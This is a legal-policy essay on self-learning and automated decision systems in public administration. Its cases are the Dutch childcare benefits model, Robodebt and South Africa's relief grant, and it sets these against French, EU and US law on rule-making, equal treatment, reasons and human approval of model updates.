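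The ministry used the term "self-learning" loosely. In November 2021 it told parliament that the benefits office was not working with any self-learning models. But *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, a government analysis published in April 2022, reports that the office had another model, which predicted problematic repayments and was due for its next training at the end of 2022. The ministry apparently counted one retrained model as self-learning but not the other.

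#### What the reviewer knew

An official, not the model, examined each selected file and decided whether the family had a right to the benefit, so formally there was a person in the loop for every adverse outcome. But the official didn't know why the file had been selected or what score it had received. They compared the application with the legal requirements and, if something looked wrong, asked the parents for documents.

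In the meantime the office held back the payment, or the requested increase if the family already received the benefit. New applicants could wait from one month to several months. Amnesty International found that parents who asked what was wrong with their application often got no answer. An official who had not been told why the model selected a file could not have told the parents. When the office later tested a replacement on 500 applications for rent benefit, it gave staff the reason for each selection and had them share it with the applicant. The replacement also used fixed indicators instead of weights learned from past cases.

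Until October 2019, the office applied the law so strictly that it could reclaim the entire benefit if parents had left even a small part of their own contribution unpaid. Repayments easily reached tens of thousands of euros. If a family owed more than €3,000, the office by default attributed the debt to intent or gross negligence, and the family lost the right to repay in instalments. According to Amnesty, the office also had a financial incentive to be this strict, because it had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

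#### Whom the model selected

Between 2014 and 2019, staff carried out about 92,000 checks on some 79,000 people whom the model had selected. About 26,000 of the checks concerned childcare benefit and 66,000 concerned rent benefit, for which the office used a similar model. The government's analysis compares people selected for childcare checks with everyone who received the benefit:

| | Selected for a check | All recipients |
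|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's average annual income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median time since the applicant's citizen number was issued | 2 years | 28 years |

People without Dutch nationality made up 21% of those selected but 4% of recipients. The government attributes part of the pattern to the benefit itself, because low-income families receive the largest payments and so risk the largest repayments. This may also explain some of the nationality gap, but the analysis does not separate the effects of income and nationality.

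In October 2018 the office removed nationality from the childcare model, but this made little visible difference. An advisory committee asked about the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores in one month of 2019, and 21% of them were not Dutch. The model still included the age of the citizen number, which the office's own documents describe as a way to determine how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Most selected people also scored high on many indicators, so removing any one would probably have left them near the top.

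The office could have discovered all this earlier. It evaluated the model's technical performance and financial yield but, by the ministry's own account, paid too little attention to the overall results. It first examined them properly at the end of 2019, when the committee asked.

#### The findings and the redress

In July 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign applicant's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that and used only the cruder distinction between Dutch and non-Dutch. The regulator found that the office had also broken the law by keeping records of second nationalities that it did not need and by searching for organised fraud by nationality. In response to a warning about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff retrieved data on all 6,047 Ghanaian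 applicants. The tax authority had also told the regulator in 2017 that it did not use nationality to select people for checks, and did not correct this until 2019. In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

The benefits office stopped running the model in November 2019 so that its staff could deal with objections and complaints. It formally shut the model down in July 2020 because it had not described the privacy risks adequately, as data protection law requires. Managers approved the impact assessment in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown.

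A parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of the parents an unprecedented injustice, and the Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The exact number of families harmed is unknown. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received the promised minimum of €30,000. By 2025, almost 70,000 had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims, many of whom were still waiting to be compensated for losses above that minimum. Some families lost their homes, and some marriages broke down under the strain.

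No one can say how many of these families the model harmed. Many victims came under suspicion because a special anti-fraud team was investigating their childcare provider, and the ministry told parliament in December 2021 that these investigations did not use the model. But according to the government's later analysis, the office had added the model's risk scores to the files of a screening team that helped to launch such investigations. Although the scores were designed to find mistakes in applications, officials also used them to choose addresses for joint inspections by several agencies, and in deciding whether to investigate people suspected of financing terrorism.

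### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage with simple arithmetic. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income people reported while receiving benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain the difference, the system divided the annual income equally across the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

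Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other half. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation counts A$13,000 of earnings in the half-year when she earned nothing. The law based her entitlement on what she earned in each fortnight, so the average could not prove that she owed anything.

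Officials had used averaging before, but a person would normally look into a discrepancy first, for example by contacting the employer. Robodebt removed most of these checks and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The department had previously carried out about 20,000 such interventions a year, but at the scheme's height it started roughly that many a week.

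In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging a person's income was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the proposal did not fit the legislation. Cabinet still approved it in 2015, on the understanding that no change in the law was needed. The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, under which the public could learn how a system works and independent experts could examine its rules.

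The government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. It refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 a person, under a settlement the Federal Court approved in 2021. After the commission revealed how much officials had known, the victims reopened their claim, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

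Robodebt applied a fixed rule that anyone could have checked with a pocket calculator, and no part of it was self-learning. Its error was therefore easier to identify than a fault in a model with dozens of changing weights. Lawyers and tribunal members did identify it early, but the government kept the scheme running for years.

### South Africa's relief grant

The South African case also involves fixed rules, but there the data changed constantly. In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults with almost no income. It was worth R350 a month at first and R370 from April 2024. Millions of people apply, and software does most of the vetting. It compares each applicant's details with official records, such as tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records, and checks whether more than R624 has come into their bank account that month. The software repeats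 these checks every month, so a person can qualify in March, fail in April and qualify again in May under the same rule.

The bank check measures money received, which is not the same as income. If a woman's relatives send her R700 for a funeral, the system may classify her as able to support herself. Outdated databases can also list someone as employed after they have lost their job.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a research organisation, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the rules, and in January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed with them. It held that the government could not accept applications only online, because many of the poorest people have no reliable internet access. It also rejected the broad definition of income, the reliance on database and bank checks, and the ban on new evidence in appeals, which meant an appeal could do little more than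 confirm what the databases showed.

The court also objected to the income limit and the value of the grant, and ordered the government to plan for increases. The limit of R624 was the official food poverty line for 2021, the monthly cost of enough food to survive. By 2024 that line had risen to R796, but the software still applied the old limit, as the regulations required.

The government sought leave to appeal. In South Africa this ordinarily suspends a court's order until the appeal is over, so the ruling did not by itself require the agency to change its vetting immediately.

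### Which failures came from learning?

One way to sort these failures is to ask whether each would have happened with a system that did not keep learning while in use, and whether it would have happened if officials had done all the work by hand.

Few of these failures depended on continued learning. The strongest candidate is the feedback loop in the Dutch model. Its first training examples came mostly from applications that staff had already checked, and some came from a register of fraud suspicions. Later examples included applications that the model itself had selected. The office also kept a watchlist of people whose every application went to an official, and the results of those checks became training data too. Officials applied the law so strictly that they recorded an application as incorrect if one payment was missing. The model learned from these records to look for similar families,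 so its selections reflected the strictness of the policy as well as any real signs of error.

It is unclear how much this loop distorted the scores. The office also trained the model on some randomly selected applications, which is the standard remedy, but the ministry did not tell parliament how many. Learning helped in one respect, because the nationality indicator lost its influence as the training data came to include more correct applications from people without Dutch nationality. Eventually the indicator no longer predicted anything, and the analysts removed it. If the model had stopped learning in 2013, it would have kept penalising these applicants at the original rate.

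The continued changes more clearly harmed the later investigation. The government's analysts could not tell how much any one indicator had contributed over the years, because the indicators and their weights had changed so often and affected one another. They could not recover the indicator scores for 2014, and the regulator found no documentation of any training before March 2016. A parent selected by the model in 2015 might never learn why. Better archives would have partly solved this problem, because an authority can recalculate an old score if it keeps every version of the model and its inputs.

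Other failures could have occurred even with a model that had stopped learning. The Austrian and Danish cases suggest that discrimination by nationality is one, and another is the use of proxies such as the age of a citizen number. Officials who receive a file without a reason also face the same problem whether or not the model has recently changed.

Robodebt reached its scale and shifted the burden of proof because it was automated, and any kind of automation could have had these effects. An official who had to telephone an employer about each discrepancy could not have started 20,000 cases a week, and might have noticed that the averages were wrong. In South Africa, automation made it possible to check millions of bank accounts every month, while the appeal rules prevented people from correcting the results.

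Much of the worst harm came from policy. Dutch officials did not need a model to reclaim an entire benefit over a small shortfall, and in the investigations of childcare providers they often did so without one. The €3,000 threshold for presuming intent or gross negligence was a fixed rule that could be applied without a computer. Australia's averaging had no legal basis, whether done by hand or by computer, and South Africa's income limit would also have been too low on a paper form. Such policy choices can be hard to see once they are in software. In 2023, Sciences Po Bordeaux, a French university institute, ranked applicants partly by how far their grades exceeded their class average and deliberately favoured students with grants. According to the Defender of Rights, these students made up 12% of the applicants that the institute's algorithm considered eligible, compared with 5% under the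 education ministry's standard tool. Both tools used rules written by people, and neither tool changed its own rules.

After the Dutch scandal, Amnesty proposed banning self-learning algorithms from public decisions that have legal effects or affect people's rights. Amnesty defined these algorithms broadly, so its ban would have covered the childcare model. If a legislature instead banned only models that update without human approval, the benefits office could have complied by having someone sign off each retrained version, and the same families would have received the same demands for repayment. Likewise, the wrongful refusals of housing benefit would continue even if the authority froze its model and ended the weekly updates.

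## Why is it a legal problem if the rules change themselves?

Freezing the housing-benefit model would not prevent its wrongful refusals, so the legal case against weekly updates cannot rest on those mistakes alone. Critics argue that a system that changes its own rules conflicts with requirements that apply to every public decision, even a correct one. In the best-known defence, from the United States, *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that government agencies can use machine learning, and even let it decide automatically, under existing administrative and constitutional law. It discusses machine learning in general, and some of its arguments suit a frozen model better than a self-learning system.

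### Can people know the rules in advance?

Unless people can find out the rules beforehand, they cannot plan around the law or object when an authority misapplies it. The housing-benefit system applies weights that the authority does not publish and that may not have existed when a household applied. The system therefore seems to judge people by rules they could not have known.

The authority refuses the highest-scoring applications without any further check, so some households meet every published condition for housing benefit and still get nothing. For these households, the cut-off score is the rule that decides the application. If officials used the score only to choose which applications to check, the authority could rightly say that the model's weights are not rules. Parliament would still set the conditions, such as the income limit, and the model would only estimate whether an applicant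 meets them. Police can similarly change how they detect speeding without changing the speed limit.

In *McLouth Steel Products v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency argued that a model it used in decisions about hazardous waste was only one tool among many. A US appeals court looked at the model's practical effect and found that it was a rule, and that the agency should have let the public comment on it first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, US agencies must generally follow the same procedure to amend such a rule as to issue it. If the housing-benefit weights counted as a rule of this kind, the authority would need 52 rounds of public comment a year.

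The agency could instead publish the learning procedure and call that the rule, since the procedure stays the same while the weights change. Some laws work similarly, such as those that tie a benefit to inflation. But anyone can look up the inflation rate, whereas an applicant cannot work out next week's weights, which depend on what officials discover about other households. Publishing the weights every week would not help much, because she might read one version and have her application decided by the next.

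Rules written by people change too, so change alone cannot be the objection. *Dynamic Rulemaking*, by Wagner, West and colleagues, counts 462 revisions to 183 rules at three US agencies, about two and a half per rule. But a revised regulation has a text and a date, so people can find out what changed and when. A frozen model also stays the same long enough for people to examine it, although applicants would learn almost nothing from the published weights of a large neural network.

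### Equal treatment a week apart

Suppose two women with irregular incomes submit identical applications a week apart. As in the earlier example, an update between the two applications raises the score from 0.57 to 0.63, so the system approves the first woman and refuses the second. An authority must treat people alike unless they differ in a way that matters legally, and the date of an application does not matter unless the law has changed. The authority has therefore treated the two women unequally without a lawful reason.

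Such cases need not be rare. In the earlier illustration of churn, a single update changed the answer for about one applicant in 48.

Good new evidence may justify updating the system, but it also applies to the first woman. The law entitles both women to the benefit or neither, so one of the decisions is wrong, and the authority should find out which and correct it. The weekly update corrects neither decision because it affects only future applications.

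The argument is weaker when an authority has a limited number of checks to distribute. Eva, the Greek border system, was meant to change which groups of travellers it selected for testing as infections spread. So a traveller selected on Monday would have little reason to complain that someone similar had passed through untested on Friday.

If a committee approved every new version, the two women would still be treated unequally, but they would have somebody to ask why their answers differed. A frozen model would treat them alike, rightly or wrongly, until the authority replaced it.

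### Officials learn too

Defenders of machine learning can point out that officials also change how they decide. An official who has just found several false claims by self-employed people may examine the next such claim more closely, and nobody announces the change. Two officials in the same office may decide the same application differently on the same day. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, trace errors and bias in public administration to the limits of human judgement and to the way groups make decisions. Case law changes as well, so a claimant may lose a case in March that she would have won in January.

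However, when a court departs from an earlier ruling, it normally explains why, and its explanation addresses the legal question both claimants raised. The woman the housing-benefit system refused has no comparable explanation. Her score rose because officials discovered that someone else with an irregular income was ineligible.

*Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, compares models with officials who have discretion. It treats change over time as a general feature of machine learning. In one invented example, a US agency uses a model to sort disability claims. The model approves claims that are very likely to succeed and moves very unlikely ones to the back of the queue. Courts would probably accept the same sorting by an experienced official, because many rules give officials broad discretion.

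The note gives two reasons for being more suspicious of the model than of an official. Officials know that a manager or judge may ask them to explain themselves, so they tend to make decisions they can defend. They also understand what the benefit is for. A model could start delaying every claimant named Daniel, whereas an official acting in good faith would realise that something had gone wrong.

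Neither reason shows that officials are always better. Coglianese and Lehr expect machine learning to reduce prejudice and mistakes, but *Machine Rulemaking* points out that a model trained on officials' past decisions can inherit their biases. Models are easier to examine afterwards in one respect, because an authority can rerun an earlier version of a model but can't have an official decide again exactly as they would have at the time. But a model's mistakes affect more people. If 50 officials shared the applications equally, one who became too strict would affect 2% of applicants, whereas a model that became too strict could affect all of them.

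### Giving the real reasons

An authority that refuses an application must usually say why, and the reasons it gives must be the ones it acted on. If a model produced the refusal and nobody can tell on what basis, the authority cannot fulfil this duty.

Whether the housing-benefit authority can explain a score depends more on the type of model than on whether it is still learning. If the model has only three weights, the authority can easily show how much an irregular income added to the score. With a large neural network, it may be unable to do so even if the network never changes. Even a full explanation of the score is not a legal reason for the refusal, because the law sets an income limit but does not disqualify people for having an irregular income. The authority would explain why the applicant resembled ineligible people without showing that she was ineligible herself.

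Coglianese and Lehr think that US agencies can give adequate reasons by disclosing the model's objective, optimisation method and input variables. They expect courts to accept this because judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), for example, the Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that the long-term storage of radioactive waste would have no environmental impact. The court reasoned that the regulator was making predictions within its expertise, at the frontiers of science.

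*Machine Rulemaking* questions whether this deference should extend to every use of machine learning. A drug regulator is an expert on drugs, but designing a model raises questions of computer science. The note also argues that a carefully designed model can still produce arbitrary results. If a statute requires an agency to consider three factors, the agency can feed the model data on all three, but the model may put almost all its weight on two or infer a forbidden factor from the data. Amazon spent years on a recruitment tool that learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". Its engineers tried to neutralise the bias but could not guarantee that the tool would not find other ways to discriminate, so the company eventually abandoned it.

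Disclosing a system's design may be enough to justify a general policy, but it does little to explain to a household why it was refused.

A narrower problem is that an authority can give the wrong reasons for a decision if the system has kept learning since making it. Suppose a household asks for reasons three weeks after a refusal, and a clerk generates an explanation from the current model. The explanation will describe weights that played no part in the refusal. When France's Constitutional Council restricted self-learning systems in 2018, it was also concerned about whether authorities could explain their decisions.

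### Can a court reconstruct the decision?

A court that reviews a refusal may need to establish how the authority reached it. Suppose the system refuses a household's application in week 10 and the court hears the case in week 36. By then, 26 weekly updates have changed the system's weights, and the same application might get a different score. If the authority has kept only the current version, the court cannot find out how the system reached the refusal.

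To reproduce the score, the authority needs the weights from week 10, the application as the system received it, the cut-off and the software. For a logistic regression with several dozen features, a year of weekly weights would fit on a few pages. A system built on a language model requires more, including its stored memory, its instructions, the documents it retrieved and the version of the model it used, which the vendor may have withdrawn. Explaining why the weights had those values also requires the training data, but data protection law limits how long an authority may keep personal files.

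This is mostly a record-keeping problem, though, as it partly was with the Dutch childcare model. The court may not need the score, because it can examine the household's income and rent and decide for itself whether the household was eligible. Reproducing the score matters more if the household alleges discrimination, or if the court wants to know how many other people the same version wrongly refused.

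Records are less helpful when somebody challenges the system as a whole. US courts normally judge a rule by the agency's reasoning when it adopted the rule, but a self-learning system may have changed by the time a court rules on it. The defect that prompted the complaint may be gone, and the system may have developed another. *Machine Rulemaking* discusses the scholar Cameron Averill's suggestion that an agency need only explain why it does not expect dramatic changes, and replies that a reasonable expectation can still turn out to be wrong.

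It proposes continuing duties instead. Agencies might have to report every year on the models they use, their error rates and any strange results, and people could challenge an agency's decision to keep using a model as well as its decision to adopt one. This would probably require new legislation. People can already petition a US agency to repeal a rule, but courts defer heavily to agencies that refuse. An annual report would also be slow for the housing-benefit authority, whose model would go through 52 versions between reports.

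### Who is exercising the power?

The law gives a particular public body the power to refuse a benefit. That body may pass the power on only as the law allows, and must stay in charge of how others use it. When a self-learning system changes its own rules, nobody chooses the new ones, so the body has handed its power to a process that nobody directs.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that using a learning algorithm need not be an unlawful delegation of power. Under the US Constitution, Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use, and courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. A learning algorithm needs a mathematically precise objective, so Coglianese and Lehr think it easily passes this test. Courts distrust delegation to private companies because companies have their own interests, but an algorithm has none. People also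 specify what it does, and they can reject its results or switch it off. Coglianese and Lehr compare it to a thermometer, since food-safety officials who use one to find the best temperature for storing fish have not delegated any authority to it. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese goes further and argues that responsible use of machine learning might serve democratic accountability better than current practice.

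Unlike a thermometer, the housing-benefit system changes how it measures every week in response to past cases, and it also acts on the results by refusing applications. A precise objective does not guarantee that the system does what the legislature intended. Parliament wants eligible households to receive the benefit, but the learning procedure fits the recorded outcomes, which omit most wrongful refusals. The objective could stay the same for years while the system's rules moved further from the law.

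Coglianese and Lehr also say that people keep ultimate control as long as an official has to sign or approve a rule. A self-learning system lacks that safeguard because its updates take effect without approval. Officials can still switch it off, but only once they notice a problem. Coglianese and Lehr accept that officials may be unable to monitor a fast system in real time, and that it may sometimes be reasonable to demand more than the power to intervene afterwards.

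The argument that an old statute lets US agencies hand decisions to a machine relies partly on *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so agencies now have less room to make this argument. The ruling does not affect the constitutional argument.

Naming a responsible person does not necessarily solve the problem. A 2019 Finnish government bill would have made an agency's director general liable for every automated decision. The parliament's Constitutional Committee criticised this as artificial because the liability was not tied to any actual role in the decisions.

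The objection is weaker if officials limit what the updates can do. The housing-benefit authority could fix most of the weights and let the others move only within a narrow range. Officials would then have chosen the range of possible rules, though not the exact rule in force each week.

### A change that nobody announces

People usually challenge a decision after they receive it, and an appeal can take months. An update changes the rules for every later applicant, so it can harm thousands of people before the first appeal succeeds.

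Suppose an update raises the share of refusals that are wrong from 5% to 10%, and later updates do not correct this. Wrongful refusals rise from about 19 a week to about 38. If the first appeal takes 26 weeks, the authority will have refused about 10,000 households by then, about 1,000 of them wrongly instead of 500.

Fixed rules can do harm on this scale too, as Robodebt did, but people can more easily notice when an authority introduces or replaces a fixed rule. In Arkansas, for example, nurses used to assess how many hours of care people with disabilities needed, until the state switched to an algorithm. In 2018 a state court barred the algorithm because the state had failed to notify the people affected. When a system changes slightly every week, there may be no obvious moment to notify anyone, and the first sign of trouble may be a gradual rise in appeals.

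For Coglianese and Lehr, the main question is whether the error rate is acceptable. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), US courts have decided how much procedure a person is due by weighing three things: the person's interest, the risk of a wrongful decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including cost. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court accepted a process in which appeals had reversed 3.3% of decisions. Coglianese and Lehr infer that courts would probably accept rates below 5%, although the case law is inconsistent. One court called an error rate of almost 19% slight, while another judicial opinion treated a rate of about 12% as high.

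By this measure, the housing-benefit authority would look very good, because appeals reverse only 1% of its refusals. If the true error rate doubled to 10% and the same proportion of people appealed, the reversal rate would still be 2%. Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that reversal rates understate errors. They suggest agencies could also test the algorithm in advance, and delay its decisions at first so that people can ask for a hearing before losing anything. But a test measures only the version tested, and a later version may be worse.

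In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2019) propose that agencies have officials decide a random sample of cases by hand, as a benchmark for the machine's results. If the housing-benefit authority set aside 5% of its applications, officials would decide about 190 a week. The system would have refused about 19 of these, one wrongly before the harmful update and two after it. Nobody could distinguish that increase from chance in a single week. After 13 weeks, the sample would contain about 25 wrongful refusals instead of 12 or 13, assuming the officials decide correctly. That would be a clear warning, but by then the authority would have refused about 5,000 households.

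### Which objections depend on continued learning?

Two remedies help to separate the objections. The authority could freeze the model, or let it keep learning while the authority stores every version with its inputs.

| Requirement | Would freezing the model help? | Would complete records help? |
|---|---|---|
| People can know the rules in advance | Partly: the rules stay fixed but may be unreadable | Very little: they document rules already applied |
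| Like cases get the same answer over time | Yes, until the authority replaces the model | No, but they can show whose answer changed |
| The authority gives its real reasons | Very little | Only by preventing explanations based on the wrong version |
| A court can reconstruct the decision | Partly: the authority must still keep the model and the inputs | Yes |
| The right body directs the use of its power | Yes, if officials chose to adopt that model | No |
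| People can challenge a change before it does wide harm | Partly: errors still spread, but the rules do not shift unannounced | Only if somebody checks them promptly |

The objections most specific to systems that keep learning are that identical applicants get different answers from one week to the next, that nobody chooses the new rules, and that the rules change without notice. Giving reasons for decisions is difficult with machine learning in general, and good records can largely solve the problem of reconstructing past decisions.

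If officials had to approve each update, somebody would be responsible for the new rules, and the authority would know when to announce them. To also treat identical applicants equally, the authority would have to find and reconsider the earlier decisions that each update would have changed.

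## May a system that revises its own rules decide alone?

An authority that approved every update before it took effect would meet several of these objections. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council required such approval for algorithms that make administrative decisions alone. The EU's Court of Justice and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court have since restricted self-learning systems too, but in cases about software that flags people for the police. Finland, Germany and Sweden have general statutes on automated decisions, but only Finland's clearly excludes learning systems.

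### France: rules set in advance

French law generally prohibits basing decisions with legal or similarly significant effects solely on automated processing of personal data. In spring 2018, parliament adopted a law that widened the exceptions and allowed public authorities to make individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council to strike down the law before it took effect.

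The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) records the senators' objections to self-learning algorithms, meaning algorithms that can revise the rules they apply. The senators argued that an authority using one cannot know which rules produced a decision, and that it hands its rule-making power to the algorithm with no guarantee that the new rules are lawful. They added that French regulations must be public, and that an authority cannot publish rules it cannot determine in advance. They also objected to all fully automated decisions, arguing that an authority that relies on an algorithm alone gives up its own judgement of each person's situation.

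The Council upheld the law but interpreted it in a way that excludes the systems the senators feared most. It first considered rule-making power, which the French Constitution gives mainly to the prime minister. In the Council's view, the law only lets an authority use an algorithm to assess a person's situation, under rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the processing) has defined in advance. The authority still needs a legal basis for its decision and may apply only the law in force. The Council therefore concluded that nobody had given up any rule-making power.

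This part of the ruling would be enough to rule out the housing-benefit system, because the system's cut-off score works as an extra rule for refusing people that is not in the law. Freezing the model or approving its updates would not fix this. A program that compares a household's income with the legal limit would pass. A program that uses machine learning only to read the figures on payslips might also pass, since the legal conditions would still determine the result.

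The Council then set out three conditions for deciding by algorithm alone:

- The decision must state that the authority used an algorithm, and the person can ask for its main characteristics. If the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use the algorithm as the sole basis for a decision.
- The person can appeal to the authority, which must then reconsider without relying exclusively on the algorithm. A court can also demand the algorithm's characteristics.
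- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions. An authority that takes a disability into account when it sets a housing benefit would therefore have to involve an official.

Finally, the Council addressed changes to the algorithm, which none of these conditions covers. The law requires the controller to master the algorithm and the way it evolves, so that the controller can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council concluded from this duty that algorithms that can themselves revise the rules they apply may not be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision "without the control and validation" of the controller.

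The duty to master the algorithm is now in Article 47 of the French data protection act. That article mentions neither self-learning nor validation, so an official who read only the statute would not find the restriction. The restriction still matters because the Council's decisions bind public authorities, as does the reasoning on which the result depends.

Parliament could try to rewrite Article 47, since the Council derived the restriction from the statute and not directly from the Constitution. But the Council upheld the law because of its safeguards, including this one, so a weaker version would be open to a new challenge. The Council used similar language in 2023 when it approved a trial of camera software for the Paris Olympics, noting that the law kept the software's development, use and any later changes under human control.

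### What must the controller validate?

The Council did not define validation, and its sentence is grammatically ambiguous. If the closing words describe how the algorithm revises its rules, the controller must approve the revisions. If they describe how the authority uses the algorithm, a single approval at the start might be enough.

Suppose the housing-benefit model has 50 weights, all of which change every week. If the authority had to approve each change, it would need 2,600 approvals a year. Few would mean much in isolation, because a rise in one weight can cancel out a fall in another. If it had to approve each version, it would need 52 approvals a year, each based on the results of the model as a whole. If it only had to approve the learning method, it could decide once on the objective, the data and the learning rate, and the updates would then take effect without further approval.

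One argument for approving only the method is that an authority that keeps every version of a simple model can explain afterwards how it scored a household in week 10, and the Council linked the controller's mastery of the algorithm to the ability to explain it. But the Council also relied on rules and criteria that the controller defines in advance. An authority that has approved only the method does not know each week's weights until the system is already using them, which is what the senators complained about.

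Having people approve each version of the model fits the ruling best, because the controller sees the new rules before they apply to anyone and nobody has to judge the weights one at a time. On this reading, a French authority may let a retrained model decide alone if people approve each version, but it may not let a self-learning system do so.

Having a committee approve each version might still not be enough for a large neural network, because the committee could test the version on thousands of past applications and still be unable to explain in detail why the network refused a particular household.

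The authority could also approve a range of rules. In the earlier example with three weights, an applicant with an irregular income and a recent move scored 0.57, just below the cut-off of 0.60. The example sets aside the fact that an irregular income is not a legal ground for refusal. If updates could change only the weight on irregular income, and only between 0.7 and 0.9, her score would stay between 0.55 and just under 0.60, and the system would approve her every week. If the upper limit were 1.0, her score could reach 0.62, and the result would again depend on when she applied.

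The authority can work out the effects of such limits before the first update. If the range is so narrow that no applicant's result can change, the authority has in effect approved every possible rule in advance, but the updates are pointless. As the range widens, approving it becomes more like approving only the method. The ruling does not specify how wide the range can be before approving it counts as approving only the method.

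The restriction applies only to administrative decisions that rest solely on an algorithm. It would not have covered the Dutch childcare model, because officials examined each selected file. It also would not cover a French bank that let a self-learning system refuse loans, although the bank would have to comply with the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

### The EU: screening air passengers

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking records to a police unit in each member state. The unit's software compares these records with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to find suspects the police do not yet know. Janneke Gerards's article in Verfassungsblog quotes an example from the European Commission: passengers on common drug-trafficking routes who bought their tickets at the last moment and paid in cash. An official reviews each match, and the unit passes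 it on to other authorities only if there are grounds for suspicion, so the software does not decide what happens to these passengers.

In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) upheld the directive in the Belgian case *Ligue des droits humains*, but interpreted it strictly, holding that the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the ruling excludes all machine learning or only changes that nobody supervises.

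#### The case for a ban on all machine learning

The court's reasons fit the broad reading. It was concerned that such systems would make redundant both the officials' review of matches and the monitoring of whether the screening is lawful. Because AI is opaque, it might be impossible to understand why a program flagged a passenger, who could then lose the right to an effective legal remedy. A large neural network that has stopped learning is just as opaque.

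Kuşkonmaz (2026), in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*, gives a recent version of the broad reading. On this account, the court accepted passenger screening because it understood the screening to rely on coded rules designed by people, and it would not have accepted self-learning algorithms because they are opaque. Kuşkonmaz describes the excluded systems as training themselves on unlabelled data, meaning records without known outcomes. This description does not depend on whether a system changes in use. It would cover a model that sorted unlabelled bookings into groups once and then stayed frozen. It would not cover Eva, the Greek border system, which kept updating itself but learned from test results, which are labels.

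#### The case for a ban on unsupervised change

Thönnes (2022) argues in *A Directive altered beyond recognition* that the court banned algorithms that can change their criteria without human intervention or review, and those too opaque for people to challenge their results effectively, but not all self-learning algorithms. The ban may have covered most of the AI software available at the time. But Thönnes warns that security agencies could get around it with software that gives satisfactory reasons, or with methods that combine machine learning and human intervention.

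Another passage of the judgment supports this reading. The court required police units to review their criteria regularly and update them as circumstances change, using their experience to flag fewer innocent people. So the court wanted the criteria to change, provided that people were responsible for the changes. On the narrow reading, software could propose new weights every month based on recent false matches, and the unit's staff could examine the proposals before using them.

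In practice, both readings exclude a model that changes without review or is too opaque for anyone to challenge its matches. They disagree about a learned model that people can understand and that they approve in every version, such as a short list of indicators with points. The court's reasons give little basis for banning such a list. Gerards also reads the judgment as allowing machine learning to set the criteria, though only under very strict conditions.

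A learned list would still have to meet the court's other requirements. The criteria must target people whom the police could reasonably suspect, take account of circumstances that point to innocence as well as guilt, and not put protected groups at a particular disadvantage, even indirectly. Gerards imagines an algorithm that links terrorism to late bookings, frequent visits to the airport toilets and messages in a certain language. The correlation might be real in the data, but a unit would struggle to justify suspecting someone because of it.

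#### A reviewer does not lift the ban

The Council's restriction does not apply to a French authority if an official takes the decision. By contrast, officials in the air passenger case already had to review every match, but the court still excluded self-learning systems, partly because they could make that review pointless. The court required people to set the criteria as well as check each match. If an official's conclusion differs from the software's, the authorities must give preference to the official's where applicable.

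The court also required member states to give these officials clear and objective criteria for their review. In *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula object that the court gave little guidance on what those criteria should be. They also doubt that officials can meaningfully assess the software's results while it produces thousands of false matches.

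#### How states have applied the judgment

By March 2025, almost three years after the judgment, some national laws still did not comply with it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, urged legislatures to amend them as soon as possible. The Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) interprets several parts of the judgment, but its recommendation on automated processing covers information and redress, not systems that learn. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, though the authorities need not always reveal the criteria themselves. If a passenger goes to court, the judges must be able to examine both the criteria and the programs.

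The board does support one kind of automatic change, which people specify in advance and which involves no learning by the system. Member states may screen flights within the EU only where a threat justifies it, and they must keep reviewing which flights they include. The board suggests that if a state already knows what will end the need to screen a flight, the system could remove the flight automatically when that happens.

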